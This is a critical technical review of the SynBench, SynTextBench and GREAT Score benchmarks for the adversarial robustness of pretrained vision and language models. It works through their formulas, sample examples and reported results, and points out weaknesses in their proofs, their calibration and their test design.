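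The score can still be useful for comparing similar models. Ko and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with ViT-B/16-in21k at five sample sizes, and ViT-B/16 scored higher at all five, whereas some older measures of representation quality ranked the two differently depending on the sample size. But scores are comparable only if they come from the same sample size and threshold, and a score of 0.33 doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the robustness remains.

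### Margins in vectors and margins in pixels

The attacked accuracies and the scores diverge because SynBench measures a representation's distance from the boundary, while an attacker changes the image.

A bound on the model's sensitivity would connect margins in the representations to changes in the pixels. If changing an image moves its representation by at most $L$ times the length of the change, then an attacker facing a margin of $m$ must change the pixels by at least $m/L$. SynBench does not estimate $L$, and the bounds that people can prove for deep networks are usually too loose to help. Scaling the margins does not solve the problem, since it removes only the overall size of the vectors. A narrow margin also does not show that an attack is easy, because there may be no nearby image whose representation lies across the boundary.

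A made-up model shows how bad the mismatch can get. Let its representation of an image be a single number $u$, the sum of the pixel values divided by $\sqrt d$ and measured from the midpoint between the classes. This number keeps all the information the task requires, so with an exact fit the score is 1. Now take a feature $v$ unrelated to the class, such as the difference between two pixel values divided by $\sqrt 2$, and place thin stripes 0.01 apart along its range, covering 0.1% of it. Whenever $v$ falls inside a stripe, the model outputs $-u$ instead of $u$.

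This change lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on any task and barely affects the margins, so the score stays above 0.99. But every image now lies in a stripe or within 0.005 of one. An attacker can therefore reverse the answer for any image with a change of length 0.005 that moves $v$ into or out of a stripe, and robust accuracy at that budget is 0%. Nobody designs such stripes into real networks, but the attacked accuracies in the table suggest that these networks contain something with a similar effect.

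### Does a good model have to pass?

Ko and colleagues present SynBench as a "necessary" and "minimum" test. They argue that samples from an ideal distribution have no labelling errors or sampling bias, so a model that does badly on them has a weakness of its own that could cause harm in real applications. They question whether a model's representations can be trusted if it cannot handle a simple artificial dataset.

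Ko and colleagues make a modest claim when they call this a minimum test, since they concede that a good score proves little and that synthetic data will miss details of real tasks. Their claim that the test is necessary is stronger, because it implies that a good model has to pass. Their 2022 preprint contains a counterexample. ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, scores 0 at a threshold of 0.7 and only 0.02 at 0.6. Yet a linear probe on the same model classifies 92.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 89.6% for ViT-B/16-in21k, which has a score of 0.20.

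A useful model could fail this test because a brightness difference of 0.026 between two images is irrelevant to almost anything a person would want to know about a photograph. Developers often train networks to ignore much larger differences, though such training does not necessarily remove the information. SimCLRv2 trains a network to give similar representations to differently coloured copies of a photograph, yet linear probes on both SimCLRv2 models are more than 99% accurate on the noise images.

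The appendices to the 2024 paper list further limits. The score concerns linear probes on two-class problems. Ko and colleagues suggest splitting a problem with $k$ classes into $k$ tasks of one class against the rest and averaging the results. They mention a few cases outside classification, such as separating foods in a picture, where the order of the scores agrees with published results, but say that they cannot fully justify the connection. For users who already have a representative dataset for the intended use, Ko and colleagues recommend running a linear probe on it instead of using SynBench.

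They also propose a check for whether Gaussian data suit a given dataset. It computes how far each image lies from the centre of the distribution and compares these distances with those that normal data would produce. The check rejects neither CIFAR-10 (p = 0.37) nor SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (p = 0.58). But neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while those in the SynBench images are independent. Because the check misses this difference, it has little power to detect a poor match.

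A more practical argument for the test is its speed. On one consumer graphics card, generating a single task took 59 seconds and scoring ViT-B/16 on it took 37 seconds, or about 80 minutes for all 50 tasks. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, took 20 hours on the same model with 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. PGD, a simpler attack, took 21 minutes, so the time saved depends on which attack one would otherwise run. Ko and colleagues have also released their code, which scores ViT-B/16 with one command.

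### Choosing ε for a linear probe

Besides ranking models, the SynBench-Score can also help a developer choose ε for ε-robust linear probing, which trains a linear classifier while the pretrained model stays frozen. At every training step, an attack changes each image by up to ε in the direction that raises the classifier's error most, and the classifier learns from the altered image. Trying out several values of ε this way takes time, so Ko and colleagues suggest computing the SynBench-Score at several values and training with the one that scores highest. For ViT-B/16, the score rises from 0.33 at ε = 0 to 0.37 at ε = 0.2 and then falls to 0.07 at ε = 0.8.

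It is worth asking why the score should rise at all. The attacker's best shift $z$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so it equals $kw$ for some positive number $k$. Substituting this into $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde\mu-z)$ and solving for $w$ gives

$$w=(\Sigma+kI)^{-1}\tilde\mu.$$

The robust classifier is therefore Fisher's rule with a constant, which grows with ε, added to the variance of every coordinate. Statisticians make the same adjustment, called ridge regularisation, when they estimate a covariance from too few samples. If the representations were Gaussian and the true covariance were known, Fisher's rule at ε = 0 would be the most accurate, and at a threshold of 0.7 it would also have the highest score. So a peak at ε = 0.2 suggests either that the representations aren't Gaussian or that the estimated covariance needed smoothing. The scores of Res50-SimCLRv2 fit the second explanation,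 since at a threshold of 0.85 they rise from 0 at ε = 0 to 0.22 at ε = 0.1.

The two budgets also have different units, because ε is a distance between representations in the score and a distance between images in robust probing. If a developer multiplied every representation by ten, the peak would move from 0.2 to 2, but the best budget for training on attacked images would not change. The theory doesn't explain why the same number should be right for both, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

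Ko and colleagues ran these on four models and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The table gives the percentage-point changes in standard accuracy and then robust accuracy, compared with an ordinary linear probe. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Model | Budget with the highest score | Dataset | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
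| ViT-Ti/16 | 0 and 0.1 (tie) | TinyImageNet | +0.3 / +1.1 | −1.5 / +0.4 | −1.9 / +2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2 | TinyImageNet | 0 / −1.0 | +0.7 / +2.5 | +0.6 / +2.4 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.2 | TinyImageNet | +0.3 / +1.3 | +0.3 / +2.0 | +0.2 / +2.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.2 | TinyImageNet | −0.1 / +4.2 | −0.2 / +6.6 | −0.3 / +0.7 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0 and 0.1 (tie) | CIFAR-10 | −3.1 / +1.4 | −5.9 / +1.9 | −6.3 / +1.6 |
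| ViT-B/16 | 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | +0.2 / +0.3 | +0.1 / +2.7 | +0.1 / +2.3 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | +0.9 / +1.2 | +1.1 / +1.4 | +1.1 / +0.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | +0.2 / −0.2 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.4 / +1.9 |

For the three larger models, the recommended budget of 0.2 gives the best robust accuracy on both datasets, with one tie. Standard accuracy usually rises slightly too, except for ViT-L/16 on TinyImageNet, where it falls by 0.2 points while robust accuracy rises by 6.6. By contrast, ViT-Ti/16's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet improves most at ε = 0.3, which is neither of the budgets that the score favours, and its standard accuracy falls by 1.9 points there. On CIFAR-10, keeping this model at ε = 0 at least avoids a loss of 3 to 6 points.

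These results are weaker evidence for the score than they look, because a developer who always used a budget of 0.2, without SynBench, would have done equally well on all three larger models. Only ViT-Ti/16 tests whether the score can identify a model that needs a different budget, and the score's values for that model are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, which are too small to support much of a conclusion.

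The CIFAR-10 gains also differ between the two versions of the work. In the 2022 preprint, Ko and colleagues found that probing with ε = 0.2 lowered standard accuracy from 95.0% to 94.6% for ViT-B/16 and from 89.6% to 88.8% for ViT-B/16-in21k, whereas the 2024 paper reports gains of 0.1 and 1.1 points. ViT-Ti/16 fell from 81.9% to 72.1% in the preprint. For ViT-B/16, replacing the ordinary probe with the robust one reduced AutoAttack's success rate by 20 points in the preprint, from 80.1% to 60.1%, but raised robust accuracy by only 2.7 points in the 2024 paper. In both versions, training the probe on attacked images made the larger models harder to attack.

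## Scoring language models on sentences built from word lists

SynBench does not carry over directly to text because language models take sequences of words as input, and these cannot be drawn from a Gaussian distribution. SynTextBench also uses a series of two-class tasks of varying difficulty and a score that combines accuracy with scaled margins, but it replaces the noise images with strings of dictionary words. It uses a Gaussian model only to approximate the vectors that the language model produces.

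### Requirements for a proxy task

Ko and colleagues call such an artificial task a proxy task, since it stands in for the real tasks a model will face. They set six requirements for it:

- Substance: the task tests whether a model's sentence representations keep the two classes far enough apart for a linear classifier.
- Difficulty: the tester can set how hard the task is.
- Feasibility: an algorithm that sees only the raw sentences can tell the classes apart to some degree.
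- Independence: the labels do not come from the model under test.
- Equity: anyone can afford to generate the task, and nobody needs private data for it.
- Informativeness: a higher score means a better model, and scores correlate well with performance on real tasks.

These requirements explain why they object to letting a language model write the sentences. A tester has some control over difficulty, and can ask a language model for lukewarm or mixed reviews, but has no numerical measure of how hard the result is. Access is a problem only with proprietary models, since an auditor could use one with public weights. The risk that a test favours the model that wrote or labelled it is harder to avoid.

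Frank and Afli's *PTEB*, a later test for models that produce sentence embeddings, does use a language model, to paraphrase the sentences of existing benchmarks at evaluation time. It combines the results of several runs. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the original label still applies, so the language model doesn't have to supply one. Unlike SynTextBench, PTEB needs a labelled natural benchmark to start from.

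### From a lexicon to a sentence

The words come from SentiWordNet 3.0, a lexicon that gives each sense of each word in the WordNet dictionary a positivity score and a negativity score between 0 and 1. Ko and colleagues put a word on the positive list if its positivity is higher, on the negative list if its negativity is higher, and on the neutral list if both scores are zero. They leave out words with equal scores above zero. The lists contain 23,147 positive, 26,440 negative and 154,993 neutral words.

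Any difference between a word's positive and negative scores is enough to label it. "Able" is labelled positive with a positive score of 0.125 and a negative score of 0, and so is "concrete", with 0.625 and 0.25. *Construction of Vietnamese SentiWordNet by using Vietnamese Dictionary* (2014) describes how a committee of eight trained classifiers, rather than people, produced the lexicon's scores. None of the eight is a model under test, so the independence requirement is met, but the labels depend on how older classifiers scored single words.

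To build a sentence, the program picks a label and then draws one token at a time. Each draw has three possible outcomes: the sentence ends, the program repeats the last unpaired word, or it adds a new word. The chance of ending comes from the English Wikipedia, and the other two outcomes split the rest equally. If the chance of ending were 10%, a repeat and a new word would each have a 45% chance. With no unpaired word to repeat, a new word would have a 90% chance.

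A new word is neutral with probability $p$. Otherwise it comes from the positive list in a positive sentence and from the negative list in a negative one. One of the positive examples that Ko and colleagues print is "smarmily smarmily fairness covetously infuse soothing subtly subtly soothing", which the program must have built like this:

| Draw | Outcome | Word | Words waiting for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
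| 1 | New word | smarmily | smarmily |
| 2 | Repeat | smarmily | none |
| 3 | New word | fairness | fairness |
| 4 | New word | covetously | fairness, covetously |
| 5 | New word | infuse | fairness, covetously, infuse |
| 6 | New word | soothing | fairness, covetously, infuse, soothing |
| 7 | New word | subtly | fairness, covetously, infuse, soothing, subtly |
| 8 | Repeat | subtly | fairness, covetously, infuse, soothing |
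| 9 | Repeat | soothing | fairness, covetously, infuse |
| 10 | End | | |

The word added last is always paired first, so the pairs nest like brackets. Three words here are never paired. Sentence lengths vary a lot because a sentence can end at any draw. One negative example is "blindly blindly", and another has 25 words.

In the examples, "gruesomely" appears in a sentence labeled positive and "sympathetic" in one labeled negative. Both words may have come from the neutral list, but few people would call either neutral. Many other entries in the lexicon are obscure, such as "shanny" (a fish) and "linanthus dianthiflorus" (a plant), so a model also needs a large vocabulary to do well.

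The task gets harder faster as $p$ rises. The example has six new words, and the chance that all six are neutral is $p^6$. Such a sentence contains no clue to its label, so no classifier can be more than $1-p^6/2$ accurate on sentences with six new words. This ceiling falls from 100% to 99% over the first ten five-point steps, from $p=0$ to $p=0.5$, but from 87% to 63% over the last three, from $p=0.8$ to $p=0.95$.

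To show that the task is feasible, Ko and colleagues use a sentiment algorithm that looks words up in SentiWordNet, the same lexicon that supplied the word lists. The algorithm's success, which declines as $p$ rises, proves that someone with the lexicon can solve the task, but not that a model with a good knowledge of English can. A model that represents "gruesomely" as an unpleasant word will lose accuracy for doing so.

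### From embeddings to Gaussian clouds

The language model turns each sentence into one vector. If the model has an encoder, which processes the whole sentence at once, Ko and colleagues average the outputs of its first and last layers. If it has only a decoder, which works from left to right, they take the vector at the last token.

Earlier researchers found that sentence embeddings spread much more in some directions than in others, and that evening out the spread improved them. This operation, called whitening, rotates the embeddings so that their directions of greatest variance align with the coordinate axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that the variance is 1 in every direction.

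Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would amplify numerical noise, so Ko and colleagues keep only the highest-variance directions needed to cover 99% of the total variance (the "energy"). For variances of 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they would keep the first two. This can remove useful information, because a direction with little variance may still separate the classes well. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with class centres at ±(1, 0.5), if the standard deviation of the second coordinate is reduced from 0.2 to 0.1, that coordinate alone separates the classes almost perfectly but has slightly less than 1% of the variance. It is therefore removed, leaving only the first coordinate, which is 84% accurate.

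The program whitens the two classes separately, which distorts the distance between them. To correct this, it multiplies the distance between the whitened centres by a ratio, which is the distance between the original class centres divided by the average distance from a sentence to its own class centre. If the original centres are 4 apart and the average sentence is 8 from its centre, the ratio is 0.5. If each whitened centre was two standard deviations from the boundary, the correction moves it to one, and accuracy drops from 97.7% to 84.1%.

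A more serious problem is that the program also whitens the test sentences by their true class. It applies one transformation to the positive test sentences and a different one to the negative ones before classifying them, which would be impossible for a new sentence whose label is unknown. The result therefore measures how far apart the classes are after whitening, rather than standard accuracy. Any accidental difference between the two transformations, such as one caused by sampling error in the covariances, can also help separate the classes. SynBench avoids this by fitting a single covariance matrix to both classes.

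### A classifier that ignores the budget

When the two class clouds are round, equally frequent and equally wide, the best classifier assigns each point to the nearer class centre, whatever the Euclidean perturbation budget ε. The classifier in SynTextBench therefore stays the same as ε changes, so the score does not reflect a choice between accurate and robust classifiers. In SynBench, the classifier for the representations can still change with ε.

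Ko and colleagues prove more generally that the best classifier is the same at every budget if the line between the class centres lies within directions of equal variance. In two dimensions, the boundary therefore does not rotate when the centres differ only along one axis of the cloud. They write that there is no robustness-accuracy trade-off when the classifiers are the same, though they still call their plot of margins against accuracy a trade-off curve.

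Whitening also hides the difference between features that are easy and hard to attack. In the original version of the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a shift of 0.5 erases its information about the class. Whitening stretches this coordinate fivefold, so the distance of its class centres from the midpoint grows from 0.5 to 2.5. The distance stays at 1 for the first coordinate, which is harder to attack, so the second coordinate now contributes most of the margin. If both classes go through the same whitening, the nearest-centre rule is Fisher's rule, which was 99.6% accurate but had the lowest robust accuracy of the three classifiers compared earlier, 64%. The later rescaling changes the distance between the clouds but not the direction of the boundary.

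The margin is also a distance between vectors, and the program never attacks a sentence by changing its words. Ko's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Representational Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (2024), uses the term "representational robustness" for robustness in a network's hidden space. That term is a better description of what SynTextBench aims to measure than robustness to edited text.

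### Working out a score

Each of the 20 values of $p$ yields an accuracy $a_p$ and an average scaled margin $b_p$ over the correctly classified test sentences. The program combines them by the same integral as SynBench, starting at the threshold accuracy $a_T$, and the result simplifies in the same way:

$$\text{SynTextBench score}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{p} b_p\,\max(a_p-a_T,\,0).$$

A version with four tasks and a threshold of 0.7 is short enough to work out by hand. The accuracies are invented, and the margins are what Gaussian classes would have at those accuracies.

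| Share of neutral words $p$ | Accuracy | Average scaled margin | Accuracy above 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.268 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.18 | 0.214 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.58 | 0.06 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 3.54 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.577, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.144. The hardest task has by far the largest scaled margin, but the threshold excludes it, as intended. With a threshold of 0.8, the third task also drops out and the score falls to 0.064.

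SynBench divides this kind of sum by the corresponding sum for the raw data. SynTextBench has no corresponding sum to divide by, because the raw sentences have no margins, so a perfect model does not score 1. A model that classified every sentence correctly with an average scaled margin of 1 would score $1-a_T$, which is 0.3 when the threshold $a_T$ is 0.7. Scores with different thresholds are not comparable, and Ko and colleagues say only that the threshold should depend on "utility".

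As with SynBench, the margins would add nothing to the accuracies if the whitened embeddings really were Gaussian.

### The models and their scores

Ko and colleagues scored nine models, the largest of which has 738 million parameters. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders. The two DiffCSE models are BERT and RoBERTa with further contrastive training, which teaches a model which sentences should have similar embeddings and which should not. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, and ST5 is a T5 model with contrastive training. The model they label "GPT" is DialogRPT, which is based on GPT-2 and trained on human feedback to rank replies in a conversation. They chose it over GPT-2 because its training included classification tasks.

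The scores depend on how many sentences the program generates for each task:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Score with 4,096 sentences | Score with 32,768 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 | 220 | 0.214 | 0.230 |
| DiffCSE-R (from RoBERTa) | 125 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| DiffCSE-B (from BERT-base) | 110 | 0.148 | 0.169 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 0.137 | 0.170 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 0.135 | 0.173 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 0.119 | 0.140 |
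| T5-base | 223 | 0.111 | 0.158 |
| T5-large | 738 | 0.103 | 0.156 |
| DialogRPT ("GPT") | 355 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

The top two models and the bottom one keep their places, but the order in between changes. BERT-large moves from fifth to third, and RoBERTa-base falls from sixth to eighth because both T5 models overtake it. T5-large's score rises by half. Across three runs at a fixed sample size, the standard deviation of a model's score is at most 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. As with SynBench, scores are comparable only if they come from equally large samples.

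SynTextBench cannot score a chat model that returns only text. A tester could ask the model to label the sentences and count the correct answers, but without vectors the tester cannot whiten the covariance or measure the margin. If the model's weights are public, the tester can use the vector at the last token, as Ko and colleagues did with DialogRPT. A company could also offer embeddings through its interface. If neither the weights nor embeddings are available, an outside auditor cannot use SynTextBench, although independent auditing is one of its main purposes.

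### Sentences without syntax

The most obvious objection to SynTextBench is that its sentences are not real sentences. Nesting gives them some structure, which Ko and colleagues compare to the recursion of human language and to the tree of dependencies between the words of a real sentence. They took the nesting rule from *Learning Music Helps You Read* by Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), who trained models on artificial languages of nested pairs and found that the training helped with human language. The reason is still uncertain. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025), a follow-up to that work, criticizes research in this area for mostly reporting surprising observations instead of explaining them.

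A structure that is useful for training may not be useful in a test. In SynTextBench, the label depends only on which list the words came from. Shuffling the words of every sentence would leave all the labels correct, so a model that ignored word order could get a top score. The nesting mainly repeats words, which makes a sentence longer without adding a clue to its label.

Ko and colleagues concede that the sentences do not encode syntax, but argue that sentence classification can work without it. They ran a standard sentiment tool on a collection of product reviews, removed 284 stop words (common words such as "the", "is" and "very") and ran the tool again. The tool gave 86% of the reviews the same label both times.

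This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list of stop words does not include "not", "no", "never" or "but", the short words most likely to reverse a judgement. Removing the other stop words also keeps the remaining words in order. "The battery is not very good" becomes "battery not good", which is still easy to understand. A fairer test would have removed the negations too, or shuffled the words.

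The 86% figure is also not especially high. The tool changed its answer on one review in seven, while the nine models' accuracies on the same collection of reviews range only from 86.9% to 91.8%. With models this close, the reviews in which grammar matters could easily determine the ranking.

*SYNTHEVAL* (2024) shows that average accuracy on ordinary sentences can conceal large differences between models. It compares two sentiment classifiers, RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On SST-2, a natural benchmark, they are 92.4% and 91.0% accurate. On sentences built from templates that test negation, comparison and changes of mind, the results are much worse and much further apart. On one template, the two models reach only 46.9% and 70.5%. On another, DistilBERT scores 0% and RoBERTa 76.9%. In the positive versions of a comparison, DistilBERT is right less than 1% of the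 time and RoBERTa almost always. Sentences made from word lists could not reveal this kind of difference because they contain no comparisons.

Models built specifically to produce embeddings also have this weakness. Zhang, Feng and colleagues built a test of sentence structure and the relations between concepts in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, and found that existing embedding models did not handle these well enough. A model could score high on SynTextBench and still fail that test.

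Ko and colleagues restrict their claims to sentence classification and exclude question answering, translation and summarisation. But negation matters in sentence classification too, and a test can include it without using a language model to write the items. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) contains 381,300 sentences that a program made by filling templates with facts from WordNet, the dictionary behind SentiWordNet. One of them is "Mirror is never an appropriate hyponym of reduction" (a hyponym is a more specific term, as "oak" is for "tree"). The program makes false statements by replacing a word in a true fact with a random one, and the rules that fill the templates also determine the correct answer when a sentence contains a negation. The sentences are stilted, and the task is to tell true from false, not to recognise sentiment. Still, word order and negation affect the answers, and the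 labels come from rules, as in SynTextBench.

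## Estimating adversarial robustness from a generative model's samples

SynBench and SynTextBench use obviously artificial inputs and measure distances between a model's representations. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses realistic images and aims to measure how far an attacker would have to change the images themselves. The images come from a conditional generative model, which produces an image of whatever class the tester names, such as a cat or a truck. The method shows these images to a trained classifier and converts the classifier's confidence in each answer into a distance.

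The quantity they want to estimate is the classifier's average margin over all images it might meet. Let $\Delta_{\min}(x)$ be the margin of an image $x$ in Euclidean distance, or 0 if the prediction is already wrong. The "true global robustness" of a classifier $f$ is then

$$\Omega(f)=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\left[\Delta_{\min}(x)\right],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of images. There is no perturbation budget in this definition.

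A test set is a sample from $P$, and a different sample can give a different ranking of models. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images at random, ranked models on them with AutoAttack and repeated this 100 times. The average rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 images was 0.907. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks with more provable robustness than their peers on one test set tended to keep that lead on a second set of handwritten digits, but much less so on images of frost on Mars. A generator can supply as many new images as the tester wants, but they follow the generator's distribution, not $P$.

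### From confidence to distance

The classifier gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1. If the tester asked for class $c$, the local score of the generated image $x$ is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\left\{f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x),\;0\right\},$$

and the GREAT Score is the average of $g$ over the generated images. The constant $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ is about 1.253.

Suppose the tester asks the generative model for a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" a confidence of 0.70 and the runner-up, "dog", 0.20. The gap is 0.50, so the local score is 1.253 × 0.50 = 0.63. Li and colleagues interpret this as a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.63 can alter the answer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so a change of that length spread evenly across them shifts each one by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

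Here is the same calculation for five invented images:

| Requested class | Confidence in that class | Highest other confidence | Gap | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Ship | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Horse | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The average score is 0.61. The classifier misclassifies the image of the dog, so that image scores zero. Without it, the average would be 0.76. No classifier can score above 1.253.

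### Where the constant comes from

The constant comes from randomised smoothing, a way of turning any classifier into one with a provable margin. The tester adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and averages the classifier's outputs. Let $h$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let $H(x)=\mathbb E[h(x+Z)]$ be its average over standard Gaussian noise $Z$. The slope of $H$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is

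$$\mathbb E\left[(u^\top Z)\,h(x+Z)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,|u^\top Z|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80.$$

Moving $x$ by a distance $r$ therefore changes $H$ by at most $0.80\,r$. If $H$ starts at 0.50, $x$ must move at least 0.50/0.80 = 0.63 before $H$ can reach zero. Li and colleagues take this lemma from *Lecture 14* (2019), course notes on smoothing. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the same radius, $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ times the confidence gap, for a classifier whose confidences are averages over noisy copies of the image.

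In GREAT Score, the Gaussian variable is the random vector $z$ that the generator $G$ turns into an image $G(z)$, not noise added to the image. Li and colleagues apply the lemma to the generator and classifier together, so $h(z)$ is the confidence gap on $G(z)$, and $H(0)$ is the average gap over all generated images. Shifting every $z$ by the same vector can therefore bring the average gap to zero only if that vector is longer than the GREAT Score.

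### What the proof covers

However, an attacker changes the image $G(z)$, not the generator's input $z$. The proof goes from shifts of $z$ to shifts of $G(z)$ without justification, and the lemma justifies this step only if the images are themselves Gaussian noise. The proof also adds the same change to every image, whereas an attacker can choose a different change for each.

The striped model described earlier is a counterexample to the theorem, which Li and colleagues state for every classifier. Suppose the generator's two classes are far apart and the striped model is fully confident in every answer. Its gap is then 1 on 99.9% of the images, which gives a GREAT Score of 1.25, but a change of length 0.005 can reverse its answer on any image.

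So the guarantee applies to an average over the generator's distribution, and to the noise-averaged gap rather than the original classifier's response to edited pixels. Certifying a single image would require smoothing over noise in that image. Even then, as *Lecture 14* points out, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and an ordinary network usually loses much of its accuracy when smoothed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) draws the same distinction between the smoothed classifier and the underlying network. A GREAT Score of 0.6 therefore doesn't establish that any particular photograph is safe from a change of length 0.5.

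Li and colleagues also checked the score against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier. For 20 generated images, the local score never exceeded the length of the change the attack found. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, the average scores were between 0.11 and 0.58, and the average lengths between 1.08 and 1.94. These results are consistent with the score being a lower bound on the smallest change, but they can't prove it, because the attack may miss a smaller change. The 17 models also came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and the bound is more likely to fail for ordinary networks, which can be very confident and still easy to fool.

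### How many images a score needs

Li and colleagues prove that the average over $n$ images is within τ of the generator's true average, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, if

$$n\ge\frac{32e\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{\tau^2}.$$

The formula gives a sample size of about 128,000 images for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. The paper uses 500 images, for which the formula guarantees an error of only ±0.80 on a scale that ends at 1.25. The proof also omits the factor of 1.253, and restoring it widens the error to ±1.0.

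The true sampling error is much smaller. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, an extension of the method, use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values in a fixed range. For a single score it gives

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{4n}},$$

which is ±0.08 for 500 images at 95% confidence. An error of 0.05 then takes about 1,160 images instead of 128,000. For the five images in the example, the error is ±0.76, so their average means very little. Neither formula covers errors due to differences between generated and natural images.

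### Calibrating the confidences

A network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function such as softmax converts the logits into confidences. The tester can first divide the logits by a temperature $T$, and lowering $T$ spreads the confidences further apart. The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so changing $T$ changes the GREAT Score but not the predictions or the smallest input change that would alter each one. As the softmax temperature approaches zero, the gap between the two highest confidences approaches 1 for every correct answer, and any classifier's score approaches 1.253 times its standard accuracy.

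The temperature can also reverse a ranking. With two classes and a softmax, the confidence gap is $\tanh(D/2T)$, where $D$ is the difference between the logits. Suppose model A has a difference of 2 on each of two images, while model B has 6 on one and 0.5 on the other:

| Temperature | GREAT Score of A | GREAT Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

At $T=1$, B's large difference hardly helps it, because a confidence gap can't exceed 1. At $T=4$, the difference helps much more, and B overtakes A.

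Li and colleagues choose the temperature by running the CW attack on the generated images and searching for the value at which the ranking by score best matches the ranking by attack. They tried four ways of turning logits into confidences, whose rank correlations with RobustBench after calibration ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, and adopted the best one. Calibration raised Rebuffi_extra's score from 0.507 to 1.216 and moved it from fifth place to first, while Augustin2020 dropped from second to ninth. The nine highest calibrated scores all lie between 1.199 and 1.216, just below the ceiling, so tiny differences determine the order. Calibration may improve a ranking, but the score can't be a measured distance, because it can move from 0.5 to 1.2 while the classifier's decisions stay the same.

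### Cost compared with attacks

Without calibration, GREAT Score needs one pass through the classifier per image. On one consumer graphics card, Li and colleagues measured 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. They report a speedup of 800 to 2,000 times, but their timings give about 450 to 1,800. For the slowest model, 500 images take about 17 seconds with GREAT Score and eight and a half hours with AutoAttack. Calibration removes much of this advantage because it runs the CW attack for 200 iterations on every image and for every model.

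The attack also shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, which an average margin hides. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly at each budget, using attacks that look for the smallest successful change. If one model has a margin of 0.5 on every image, and another has a margin of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest, both average 0.5. But at a budget of 0.4, the first model is 100% accurate and the second is 50% accurate.

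GREAT Score's speed is no help if its estimate is too high. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate methods for estimating a model's probability of failure can miss adversarial inputs and so overstate its robustness. The warning also applies to GREAT Score, because it never searches for such inputs.

### An audit of face-analysis services

Because GREAT Score needs only the classifier's confidences, an outsider can compute it for a service whose model is secret. Li and colleagues tested six online services that classify faces as male or female. They generated and uploaded 500 faces for each of four groups, so the audit exposed no real person's photograph.

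| Service | Old | Young | With eyeglasses | Without eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaFace | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| Inferdo | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.669 |
| ARSA-Technology | 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 1.082 |
| DeepFace | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Baidu | 1.097 | 1.029 | 0.931 | 1.134 |
| Luxand | 1.091 | 0.912 | 0.673 | 1.010 |

All six services scored lower on faces with eyeglasses, by 0.20 to 0.43. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, since the sampling error is about 0.08 per score. The age gap is large for BetaFace, Inferdo and DeepFace. Li and colleagues call the other three services' scores comparable, though Luxand's gap of 0.18 is almost as large as DeepFace's 0.21.

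It is less clear that these are differences in robustness. The "correct" labels came from another gender classifier, not from people, so if that classifier makes more mistakes on faces with eyeglasses, every service gets a lower score for disagreeing with it. Comparisons between services are even weaker, because each company decides how to scale its confidences. Baidu's high scores could partly reflect a lower temperature. Comparing groups within one service largely avoids that problem, since the scaling is presumably the same for every face.

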